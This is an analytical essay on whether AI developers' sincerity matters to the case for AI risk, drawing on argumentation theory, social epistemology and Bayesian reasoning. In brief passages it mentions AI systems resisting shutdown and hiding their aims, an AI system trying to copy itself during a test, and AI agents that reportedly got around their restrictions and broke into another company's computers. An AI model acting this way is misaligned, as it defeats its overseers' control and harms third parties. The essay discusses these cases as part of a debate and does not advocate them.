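# Does it matter to the case for AI risk whether AI developers believe their own claims?

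## What developers claim and what the case for AI risk rests on

Leaders and researchers at the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) say that their systems match human intelligence or soon will, and that such systems could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. Critics call these claims hype that helps companies sell products, attract investors or shape regulation. Others reply that the speakers' motives have no bearing on whether the danger is real, or that people should be alarmed when a company talks this way, whether or not it means what it says. The disagreement is about how much a developer's sincerity can show about the danger, and how much of the argument for AI risk depends on that sincerity.

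The dispute intensified in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading developers, resigned with a public post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. Coxon had insisted that the warning was not a marketing stunt, but commentators soon replied that it worked as one anyway, including Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and the communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* had made the same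 argument in May. Later in September, three Spanish AI specialists took questions on the dispute at a press briefing, which SMC Spain covered in *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026).

Although the dispute is about marketing, several of the critics accuse nobody of lying. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". Even Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), who are dismissive of the warnings in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, describe an industry subculture that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. These critics object that the belief is wrong, that it serves the industry, or both. So "hype" covers several different charges, and it helps to separate them.

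### Capability claims and danger claims

A capability claim is a developer's statement about what its systems can do or soon will do. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an essay on January 5, 2025, that the company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large technology companies, cites the essay as one of many assertions that AGI is close.

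A danger claim is a developer's statement that its systems, or their successors, could cause grave harm. Hubinger's post of September 9, 2026 is an especially clear example. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities).

Claims that an AI system could kill everyone usually imply that the system is very capable, which is why the argument that such claims are a sales pitch is plausible. A highly capable system might still be perfectly safe, so a capability claim does not imply a danger claim. Some dangers also do not require a capable system. If a hospital relies on a diagnostic program that is much worse than advertised, patients can be hurt because the capability claim was false.

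A speaker is sincere when they believe what they assert. Sincerity doesn't require being right or having good motives, since someone paid to make a claim may still believe it. People easily infer that a claim is true because the speaker means it, or false because the speaker profits from it. Neither inference is safe, because for both kinds of claim, what a speaker believes can differ from what is true.

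Whether developers believe their claims about AI capability does not settle whether those claims are true. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative that was supposed to bring general advances in AI. The AI Now Institute describes it as a failure, and its account does not depend on anyone having lied. Conversely, a chief executive might predict AGI within two years purely to close a funding round, privately doubt it, and turn out to be right, because the engineers' progress does not depend on what the executive believes.

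Sincerity also doesn't determine whether a claim about danger is true. Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), recalls the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create black holes that swallowed the Earth. That fear was sincere but wrong. An executive could also warn about AI-designed pathogens only to win a licensing rule that smaller competitors cannot afford, and the warning could still be true.

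### What counts as AGI

Whether Altman's claim is true depends on what AGI means, and definitions differ more than the common use of the word suggests. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes AGI as its promoters imagine it, as a system that can perform all human intellectual tasks and perhaps exceed people at them. Requiring "all" tasks is far more demanding than requiring "most", because on a strict reading the claim is false if people stay ahead at even one.

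The AI Now Institute, drawing on work by the journalist Brian Merchant, dates the term to 1997. People then used it to mark a contrast with expert systems, which apply hand-written rules within a narrow field. OpenAI and other companies revived it in the 2010s, first as a name for a technical goal and later as a central part of their marketing.

Another definition of AGI is commercial. In December 2024 the news site TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer at the time, treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. A system could meet that definition by doing a few kinds of office work very cheaply, even if it were very bad at much else, while a system that matched people at everything could fall short because it lost money on every use. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree about everything a system can do and still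 disagree about whether it is AGI.

This matters a good deal when judging whether a particular executive's statement was true. It matters less to an argument about harm, which can name the abilities it depends on, such as breaking into computers or carrying out long projects without supervision, instead of using the label.

### Hype and criti-hype

Hype is a claim that goes beyond the evidence available at the time and serves to raise interest, money or status. It can later turn out to be true, and people can hype things they believe in. Altman's claim shows how hard the word is to apply. The AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, in which 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Altman was evidently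 well ahead of opinion in the field. But AI has advanced a great deal since then, and the survey is better evidence of how the claim looked in early 2025 than of who was right.

Belsunces Gonçalves adds a category of "deep hype" for promises so vast, and so far off in an undefined future, that hardly anyone can check them now. Ordinary product hype can usually be checked when the product launches. Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to check even when they come with a deadline. Hubinger's figure implies a chance of less than 90 percent that the next decade passes without AI causing human extinction, while someone who put the risk at 1 percent would put that chance at 99 percent. Ten years without extinction would therefore be weak evidence for either estimate over the other. That is a reason to look for evidence in how systems behave now, though it does not show that the forecast is wrong.

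Some scholars criticize AI hype for its effects rather than its inaccuracy. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argues that hype is harmful because it helps concentrate power and resources in the AI industry, spread AI rapidly from sector to sector, and deprive the public of its say over the technology's direction. Green rejects the usual view that the trouble with hype is that it misdescribes AI and that the cure is better public understanding. An accurate claim could have all the effects Green describes. Calling a claim "hype" can therefore mean either that the evidence does not support it or that it shifts power to the AI industry, and a critic who proves only the second has not shown that the danger is unreal.

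The meaning of "criti-hype" has shifted further. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". His main targets were outside critics, the academics and journalists who accept a promoter's inflated predictions but present them as bad news instead of good. In *cyber big tech wants you to think ai will kill us all*, a Vice podcast episode about Vinsel's idea, the presenters admit that their own newsroom is often fond of such criticism. But in the same introduction they attribute the talk of ruin to people who are selling something, and later writers have made that the term's main sense. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) uses it to mean hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes the power of technology.

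The critics Vinsel described were too trusting, but here the speaker is the developer rather than a critic. A developer who practices "self-criticism" to promote a product sounds manipulative, so readers may infer a charge of insincerity even when the writer, like Seymour, expressly declines to make one.

### The argument in outline

The case for AI risk is the arguments and evidence that AI may cause grave harm, as distinct from anyone's assertion that it may. The most severe is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Versions of the case differ, but most include something like the following steps, only some of which use a developer's word as a premise.

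1. Much more capable AI is likely, or at least likely enough to plan for. The support comes from measured progress and from the money and computing power going into the work. People often add that the companies themselves expect it, and there a developer's word does serve as a premise, though others can take its place.

2. Developers cannot reliably specify the goals they want such a system to have, or check which goals it has picked up in training. A system can become more capable without its aims getting any better. Researchers can study this problem in existing systems. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is testimony, a statement offered as a reason to believe something because of who says it. It adds weight here, but the step does not need it.

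3. A capable system with a wrong goal would have reasons to resist shutdown, acquire resources and conceal what it was doing, since these things help with almost any goal. This is a philosophical argument, which Seymour traces to Nick Bostrom. No developer's word enters into it.

4. Nobody could undo some of the resulting harms. The normal way of making technology safe is to release it, see what breaks and fix it, and that method fails if the first serious mistake is also the last. Again the step uses no developer's word.

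5. People could also use capable systems to do harm on purpose, for instance to design weapons. This is a separate route to disaster, and it needs no wrong goal in the system, since a perfectly obedient one would do. Outside testers can supply evidence on released systems. For systems still inside a company, the developer's own report may be the only information available.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. If one accepts this and disregards everything developers have ever asserted, the arguments about goals and irreversible harm stay the same. Figures like Hubinger's 10 percent would have to be dropped, since they are personal estimates with no published calculation behind them. We would also know less about unreleased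 systems and about timing, which matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to act this year or in twenty years.

The case for AI risk may still be unsound, and the better objections challenge its steps directly. In a Jacobin essay, Seymour argues that a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers who ascribe goals to it are, in Seymour's view, describing regularities in its output, and a regularity cannot cause anything, let alone generate further goals such as self-preservation. But Seymour also grants that ascribing goals predicts what the systems do in a range of tested circumstances, which considerably weakens the objection. If a system reliably acts toward some end and gets around obstacles, the damage is the same whether or not anything inside it counts as a goal. The objection still has force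 on the narrower question of whether such behavior would extend to resisting shutdown or seeking power, which experiments can help settle.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna dispute the prediction that AI will become capable. As Phillips reports in Jacobin, they regard current systems as elaborate autocomplete, which strings words together by statistical pattern without understanding what the text means. Bender and colleagues therefore group "doomers" with "boosters", since both are convinced that autonomous and powerful AI is on its way. If the systems really are that limited, the argument that AI could cause harm by pursuing the wrong goals fails, and so does much of the argument about misuse. This is a serious objection, and whether it succeeds depends on what AI systems can do, not on whether the people who sell them are honest.

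### Three separate questions

Whether a claim like Hubinger's is true and whether the speaker believes it are separate questions, and an answer to one seldom settles the other. The evidence on whether it is true is about AI, including how systems perform, how they behave in tests, and whether the reasoning in the outline holds up. The evidence on whether the speaker believes it is about a person or a company, including what they said before they could make money from it and what they gave up for it. Developers' beliefs could be evidence for the claim if developers know things that outsiders do not and their beliefs reflect what they know, but that needs a separate argument.

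What to do about AI risk depends on values and the drawbacks of each measure, as well as on facts. A 10 percent chance of extinction would justify measures that a 10 percent chance of a failed product would not. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced research until the United States has a strict safety regime. One could support or oppose the bill without a view on whether Coxon meant every word. Phillips, who thinks the danger is real, wants organized labor and state regulation to confront it together. Green, who sets aside whether the industry's claims are scientifically valid, wants people to build collective power against its hold on AI. Although they differ on what is wrong with the warnings, both want the companies to have less freedom to act as they choose.

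## When a speaker's motive bears on whether a claim is true

Critics of AI companies often say that warnings about AI help to sell it. If the critics are right, whether a reader should change their estimate of the danger depends on whether that reader treated the warning as a set of reasons to check or took the speaker's word for it.

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though daydreams are a poor source of ideas about chemistry. The fallacy can also make people too trusting, as when they accept a weak argument because a famous scientist made it.

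People often reject a claim because the speaker gains if others believe it. Many logic textbooks call this argument from motive a circumstantial ad hominem and list it among the fallacies of irrelevance. A crude version in the AI debate would be that companies profit from talk of superintelligence, so superintelligence is not dangerous. That doesn't follow, because companies can profit from true statements too.

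Douglas Walton, a philosopher at the University of Winnipeg, thought that such arguments are sometimes legitimate. In one of his examples, Bob and Wilma are discussing acid rain. Wilma argues that reports exaggerate the problem and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that Wilma is on the board of a coal company, which she had not mentioned. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, regard this as a good move because it gives the others a reason not to take what she says at face value. (They call it the "bias type" of ad hominem and reserve "circumstantial" for charges of inconsistency.) It shifts the burden to Wilma, who can meet it by, for instance, citing an independent agency that investigated and reached the same conclusion. Bob would be committing a fallacy if he treated her directorship as settling the dispute about acid rain.

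On this account, an argument from motive is most useful when hard evidence is too thin to settle a question and people have to rely on witnesses or authorities. It is least defensible when it leaves the other person no possible reply, which logicians call poisoning the well. Krabbe and Walton give the example of a journalist who insists that a politician can never assess an issue objectively because of the politician's party.

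Wilma is also open to criticism whichever side she takes. If she had argued that acid rain was serious, critics could have said that she was helping to cause it. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after Peter Houtlosser, who pointed it out in a 1991 discussion of the example. AI executives are in much the same position. Critics can say that executives who warn about their systems are advertising how powerful the systems are, and that those who offer reassurance are protecting sales. Both suspicions may be reasonable. But critics can raise one or the other whatever an executive says, so these objections can't help anyone work out which statement is true.

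David Hitchcock, a philosopher at McMaster University, defends arguments from motive more strongly. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, he agrees that it would be a mistake to allege bias as proof that an opponent is wrong, but he doubts that people really do this, though textbooks tend to assume they do. In 2005 Howard Barker, a Canadian government scientist, showed an audience a slide stating that people with much to lose from new policies were behind almost all the criticism of climate predictions. This looks like a textbook fallacy, but when Hitchcock suggested by email that such remarks usually serve as a warning to scrutinize an argument carefully, Barker agreed enthusiastically. Since Hitchcock proposed this reading first, the exchange is weak evidence of what the audience took from the slide. Still, the reading fits many critics of AI companies. Seymour, for example,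 calls the warnings a sales pitch but gives a separate argument that language models have no goals.

### Arguments and testimony

A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word for a claim, as with testimony, but not when the speaker gives an argument whose reasons they can check. Hitchcock relies on this distinction in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*. If a claim rests only on the speaker's word, there is no argument, so someone who questions the speaker's credibility is not replying to one.

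The argument that a capable system would have reason to resist shutdown, whatever its goal, would be just as good or bad if nobody knew who wrote it. But Hubinger's 10 percent figure would be almost no evidence if it were anonymous, because the main reason to take it seriously is that Hubinger works on the problem and may know something.

Krabbe and Walton discuss a mother who smokes and tells her son that smoking is bad for his health. "You smoke," the son replies. If he concludes that smoking is harmless, he has made a serious mistake. But he may only doubt her sincerity, in which case he can reasonably ask why he should take her medical facts on trust. He could settle the matter by looking the facts up.

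Many warnings about AI mix argument and testimony. A company might report that an unreleased system tried to copy itself during a test, and then argue that more capable systems would do this more successfully. Outsiders have to trust the company about the test, so its motives matter when they assess the report, but they can judge for themselves whether the prediction follows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction, want readers to concentrate on the arguments. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to the book, they consider the suggestions that chief executives talk about danger to create hype or to look responsible to worried researchers and lawmakers. They reply that neither motive affects "the facts about how smart machines would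 behave", whether talking about the danger makes or loses money. They concede only that the profit motive "can tell us a little about how much to trust the CEOs".

Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how to assess an argument, but most people cannot assess the case for AI risk. Doing so requires a view on, among other things, whether training gives AI systems goals that their developers did not intend, and specialists who have spent years on that question disagree. A legislator who has to vote on a bill next month cannot become a specialist first, so in practice the legislator has to decide which specialists to believe. It is sensible to ask what each of them stands to gain. This is the strongest reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, and it applies to nearly everyone who has to form an opinion about AI risk.

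Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept in practice that a speaker's motive affects credibility. They say that researchers with "zero corporate incentives", including themselves, were giving these warnings years before the AI companies existed. They also mention a Nobel laureate, a series of whistleblowers, the late Pope, and Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission and in 2023 put the chance that AI kills everyone at perhaps 15 percent. All of this is testimony, and the remark about incentives treats the absence of a financial interest as a reason for trust. That seems fair, but it implies that a financial interest makes a witness less credible.

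### How lay people can weigh experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Many of the experts' statements are "esoteric", meaning the novice can't tell whether they are true. Goldman thinks the novice can still look at how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, what credentials they have, what interests and biases might affect them, and how often they have been right.

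Novices can learn something from a debate even if they cannot follow every step. If one expert answers each objection while the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman cautions that speed and polish are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. This caution applies especially to chief executives, who get a lot of practice at public speaking.

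Counting the experts who agree with a claim can overstate the evidence for it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even if the guru is usually right. Another person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is less likely to agree when the claim is false than when it is true. Goldman calls someone who would agree equally often in both cases a "non-discriminating reflector". Hubinger's agreement with Coxon therefore counts for more if Hubinger reached the view through separate research than if they both picked it up from the same colleagues at Anthropic. Khan and the Pope have no AI to sell, but they are not specialists, and their concern adds little if they were relying on specialists who have already been counted. The same problem arises with skeptics who have all read the same few critics.

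Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the research sponsored by nonprofits, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of the research sponsored by drug companies. Part of this gap could arise if companies mostly pay for research on drugs they expect to do well. But interests can also affect how researchers interpret their results, and Goldman points out that this makes their opinions less accurate "even if sincere". So it isn't enough for an AI company to show that its staff mean what they say, because a researcher can honestly hold a belief that the job made easy to acquire.

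Biases that a whole field shares are harder for novices to detect, because comparing one expert with another doesn't reveal them. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually exaggerates its evidence, especially to outsiders, to win funding. This could apply both to AI safety researchers whose funders already think the danger is serious and to engineers whose salaries depend on customers trusting AI.

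Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have knowledge that novices lack. Nobody can usefully wait to check a forecast of extinction, but people can check the same forecaster's predictions about smaller, earlier failures.

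All of this assumes that expert opinion is worth having. Mizrahi questions that in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Mizrahi had earlier argued that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance. This is a problem for estimates like Hubinger's 10 percent, and equally for confident assurances that the risk is close to zero. It is less of a problem for an expert's report of what a system did in a particular test, which depends more on observation than on forecasting.

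### Why sincerity is neither necessary nor sufficient

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that speakers in an honest discussion implicitly claim that their statement is true, that they mean it, and that it fits the norms of the situation. One of these claims can be false while the others are true. For example, if an executive publicly asks for AI regulation while privately lobbying against it, that is evidence that the executive does not mean what they say, but it does not settle whether unregulated AI is dangerous.

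A speaker can give reliable testimony without believing it, as the philosopher Jennifer Lackey showed with the example of a devout creationist who teaches biology. The teacher does not believe that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she researches evolutionary theory for her lessons and accurately tells her students that humans evolved this way. The students learn a fact that their teacher rejects. As Lackey told Marshall in *on testimony*, "unreliable knowers may nonetheless be reliable testifiers". Similarly, a company's safety report could be reliable if careful staff compile it and the law punishes false statements, even if the chief executive who signs it thinks the exercise is silly.

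Zimmerman (2008), in a review of Lackey's *Learning from Words*, finds the example of the teacher convincing but disputes the lesson that a speaker's words matter more than the speaker's beliefs. People who conscientiously say true things they do not believe are rare. Liars, flatterers and schemers are much more common, so Zimmerman thinks it rational to reject statements that do not reflect the speaker's own views. This is a good objection to ignoring sincerity altogether. The teacher is reliable because her research and sense of duty keep her statements close to the evidence. An executive giving an interview may be under no such constraint. If so, the executive's belief in a claim may be the only thing connecting it to the facts, and learning that the executive does not believe it is a good reason to stop relying on it.

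Sincerity is not enough either. In another of Lackey's examples, which Zimmerman also discusses, a normally reliable woman named Helen sincerely tells Fred that her friend Lucy is a trustworthy expert on birds. Helen is wrong, because Lucy is incompetent and often insincere. Lucy then tells Fred that albatrosses have the largest wingspan of any wild bird, which is true, but she believes it only through wishful thinking. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job to warn the public about AI could be sincere but mistaken, as Helen was.

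Some speakers have no particular belief about whether what they are saying is true. *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt 1988) distinguishes them from liars. A liar intends to deceive and so must have some view of what the truth is, while a bullshitter just wants the statement to have a certain effect. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis 2025) calls this indifference to truth and falsity "alethic indifference". A review of Frankfurt in Philosophy Now adds that bullshit, unlike a lie, may happen to be true. For example, an executive who gives a 20 percent chance of doom on a podcast because 20 sounds thoughtful is bullshitting, even if 20 is about right.

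The debate over AI companies tends to focus on whether executives believe their warnings or are lying. Indifference to the truth may be more common than lying, and in one respect it is worse for the listener, because an indifferent speaker's claims have no consistent relation to the facts. If a speaker knew the facts and always stated the opposite, a listener who noticed the pattern could learn the facts by reversing each claim.

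Other people may then repeat the executive's figure in good faith. According to Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In*, a person who sincerely repeats a bullshit news story spreads bullshit without bullshitting. An honest employee who quotes a number the chief executive made up does the same, and the employee's honesty doesn't make the number more reliable.

Frankfurt also doubted how well people know their own minds. At the end of the 2005 book edition of *On Bullshit*, he argues that facts about ourselves are no more solid than other facts, and that to this extent "sincerity itself is bullshit". That seems too strong as a general rule, since people often know that they are lying. But it is a reason for caution when trying to discover what a chief executive "really" thinks about extinction, because someone whose job rewards expressing confidence to investors and concern to legislators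 may not have a settled opinion.

### A worked example with invented numbers

How much a warning should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it is not. This is the likelihood ratio, which Goldman also uses to analyze agreement among experts. The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate the method.

Suppose someone thinks, before hearing from any executive, that advanced AI has a 20 percent probability of being dangerous. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 200 would then be dangerous and 800 safe. Suppose also that an executive would give a warning in 90 percent of the dangerous worlds and, perhaps out of excessive caution, in 30 percent of the safe ones. That makes 180 dangerous worlds and 240 safe worlds with a warning. A listener who hears the warning is in one of these 420 worlds, so the probability of danger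 is now 180 out of 420, or 43 percent. The warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 (90 divided by 30) and roughly doubles the probability of danger.

Now suppose leaked emails show that the executive would have given the warning whether or not the danger was real, because it attracts investors. If the executive warns in 90 percent of dangerous worlds and 90 percent of safe ones, there are 180 dangerous worlds with a warning and 720 safe ones. The probability of danger given a warning is 180 out of 900, or 20 percent, which is the same as the listener's estimate before hearing it.

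A critic might go further and argue that companies with weak products warn more, because they have little else to attract attention, and that weak products are less dangerous. If companies would give warnings in 40 percent of the dangerous worlds and 80 percent of the safe ones, there would be 80 dangerous worlds with a warning and 640 safe ones, so a warning would lower the probability of danger from 20 percent to 11 percent.

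| Speaker | Warns if AI is dangerous | Warns if AI is safe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who responds to the evidence | 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| Executive who would warn regardless | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Companies that warn more when products are weak | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 11% |

Using odds is a shorter way to get the same results. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 0.75, which is a probability of 43 percent.

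Showing that a warning is hype normally returns the listener's probability from 43 percent to 20 percent, because it cancels the support the warning provided and leaves the other evidence unchanged. To push the probability below 20 percent, a critic would need evidence that companies are more likely to give warnings when the danger is absent than when it is present. A profit motive alone does not show this, since a company could want investors just as much whether or not the danger is real.

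Anyone who treats warnings as evidence of safety also has to treat silence as evidence of danger. If companies warn more when their products are weak, they would stay silent in 120 of the dangerous worlds and 160 of the safe ones, so silence would raise the probability of danger to 43 percent. A critic who believed this should become much more worried whenever the companies stopped talking about extinction. Probably few critics think this way, and most who cite hype as a reason for calm would do better to say that the warnings are not evidence either way.

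Real cases are likely to be less clear-cut than leaked emails. A motive usually weakens testimony without making it completely uninformative, though people may suspect that a speaker who loses nothing by giving a warning would give it regardless (economists call such statements cheap talk). If the executive would warn in 90 percent of dangerous worlds and 60 percent of safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the warning raises the probability of danger from 20 to 27 percent.

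The starting figure must also come from something other than the executive's warning. Someone who worried about AI only because executives called it dangerous should drop most of that worry on learning that they would have said so whether or not it was true. That discovery returns the person to whatever they would have thought without the executives, though it may feel like proof that AI is safe.

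Additional warnings add evidence only if they are at least partly independent. If two executives each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3, the first raises the probability that the claim is true from 20 to 43 percent. The second raises it to 69 percent if the executives reached their conclusions separately, but leaves it at 43 percent if one is merely repeating the other.

### Interested denials

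People who say AI is safe, such as executives who sell it, can also have a stake in being believed. Anyone who discounts a warning because the speaker profits from it should also discount a reassurance from a speaker with a similar stake. Checking whether they do is a good way to tell if they are using motive to weigh evidence or to dismiss a conclusion they dislike.

The same arithmetic applies to claims that AI is safe. Suppose the probability of danger is again 20 percent, and an executive would say that AI is safe with 90 percent probability if it is safe and 30 percent probability if it is dangerous. Hearing the executive say so should lower the probability of danger to about 8 percent. If we then learn that the executive would have said it either way, the probability returns to 20 percent.

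Applying the test does not always mean discounting every statement equally, because an interest may favor one kind of statement more than another. The cancer research that Goldman cites is an example of reassurance from interested parties, since the companies selling the drugs sponsored very little research that reached unfavorable conclusions. Barker's complaint about climate critics also concerned people who stood to lose money if the danger was real. AI companies may be unusual because warnings can also help them, but that is no reason to trust their reassurances more than a drug company's.

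The test also applies to people outside the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares have no AI product to promote, but they have a book to sell and reputations that depend on the danger being real. Academics who made their names debunking AI hype have a comparable stake in the danger turning out to be exaggerated. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) are inconsistent about motives in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey that argues against the skeptics. They say in the introduction that they will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive. The later position is better for a survey of arguments, because an argument's soundness does not depend on who makes it.

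A novice who ignored everyone with a stake would have few informed people left to listen to, since most people who understand the technology well build it, receive funding to study it or have taken a public position on it. Goldman notes that interests often compromise the credibility of both rival experts. The novice can still compare those interests and give more weight to the expert with less to gain.

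## The argument that developers are either reckless or dishonest

People who can't tell whether AI executives mean their warnings may still feel that something is wrong in either case. Executives who believe that their product could kill everyone should not be building it, and executives who don't believe it should not be saying so. This is an either-way argument, meaning one that reaches the same conclusion whether or not developers are sincere. In full, it goes roughly like this:

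1. Leaders of AI companies say that their systems are or soon will be generally intelligent, and that such systems could be catastrophic.
2. Either they believe this or they do not.
3. If they believe it, they are reckless to go on building.
4. If they do not, they are deceiving the public about products that people rely on.
5. People outside a company should control what it does if it is reckless or deceives the public in this way.
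6. So people outside the AI companies should control what they do.

The argument is logically valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. The first four premises support only distrust of the companies. The argument needs the fifth premise, a judgment about policy, to get from distrust to regulation.

The argument that developers are either reckless or dishonest doesn't show that AI is an existential risk. It is meant to work even if executives made the danger up, so it can't also show that the danger is real. Developers could also be reckless without the danger being real, just as a driver who thinks the brakes have probably failed and speeds down a hill anyway is reckless even if the brakes work.

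### How people use the argument

Many writers who seem to make the either-way argument use only half of it. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, from spring 2026, quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". It then gives readers "two options". They can dismiss Altman as unserious and assume that humanity should do nothing, or take the executives at their word and ask what can be done. These options lead to opposite conclusions, so this is not an either-way argument. The article also overlooks that if Altman is unserious, the head of a very large company is misleading people, which is itself a reason to act. Gizmodo prefers to take the executives at their word, and suggests that anyone else who testified to having made a tool that could end the world would be "immediately marched out in handcuffs".

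Senator Sanders also relies mainly on what developers admit. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate speech on February 25, Sanders (2026) quoted industry leaders who expect AI to replace most workers, and asked whether they were exaggerating. "Perhaps," he answered, but "we should listen carefully". A month later, the draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed warnings from industry leaders among its proposed findings of Congress. In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, each of which had publicly committed to stop or slow down if its systems became too risky to control. In the letter, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, he told them to "stand by your words".

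In *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), Sanders argues that if company leaders "acknowledge that they are losing control" of a dangerous technology, society would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. Sanders gives this as the reason for the planned pause and for the ban on superintelligence, later introduced as a bill (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The argument depends on the leaders being sincere, so it gives someone who thinks their admissions are a sales pitch no reason to support a ban. Sanders also has other evidence, including a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents got around their restrictions and broke into another company's computers.

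Four nonprofits that sued the leading AI companies in November combined the two kinds of evidence more carefully. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a series of warnings from executives, along with Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong", and cite science and independent experts. They use the executives' words to show what the companies knew, and they offer separate evidence that the danger is real, which would remain even if a court decided that the warnings were insincere.

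Critics who think the warnings are overblown also make either-way arguments. Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, a post on the blog of the LPE Project (a network of scholars of law and political economy), discusses employers who claimed to have replaced workers with AI and later quietly rehired people, sometimes as gig workers. These employers may have believed that AI could do the work, or they may have wanted an excuse to make the jobs more precarious. "Either way", Scherer writes, the hype about AI makes such tactics possible, so policymakers should reject the hype. The argument has the same form, though it concerns companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. Scherer's conclusion is nearly the reverse of Sanders's, and Scherer criticizes Sanders for accepting the industry's story that AI is about to transform everything.

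Lennard (2026) makes a similar argument about developers in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. "Regardless of what these CEOs and their employees actually believe," Lennard writes, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. This is the distraction claim, that fear of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Lennard and Scherer object to the effects of what companies say, so they can leave aside whether the companies believe it. But they do need evidence that the talk has those effects on audiences.

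### Whether the two options cover every case

The argument works only if every executive who doesn't believe a claim is being deceptive in making it, but some may be unsure whether it is true.

The claims are also usually about what could happen. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Someone with that view thinks AI will probably not go really badly but can truthfully call it potentially catastrophic. So an executive who is unsure about the outcome still counts as a believer, because a serious chance of disaster is enough to raise the question of recklessness.

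Other states of mind fit neither charge well. An executive could sincerely believe the danger is under control because believing otherwise would mean giving up a fortune. That executive is neither lying nor knowingly taking a risk, but may be negligent. Another executive may not care whether the warnings are true, as in Frankfurt's account of bullshit. This executive misleads the public without believing anything that contradicts what they say.

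| What the leader thinks | Charge that fits best |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe is a serious possibility | Recklessness |
| Unsure, but cannot rule catastrophe out | Recklessness, if the possible harm is great enough |
| The danger is under control, because any other view would be too costly to hold | Negligence |
| No settled view, and says whatever is useful | Misleading the public |
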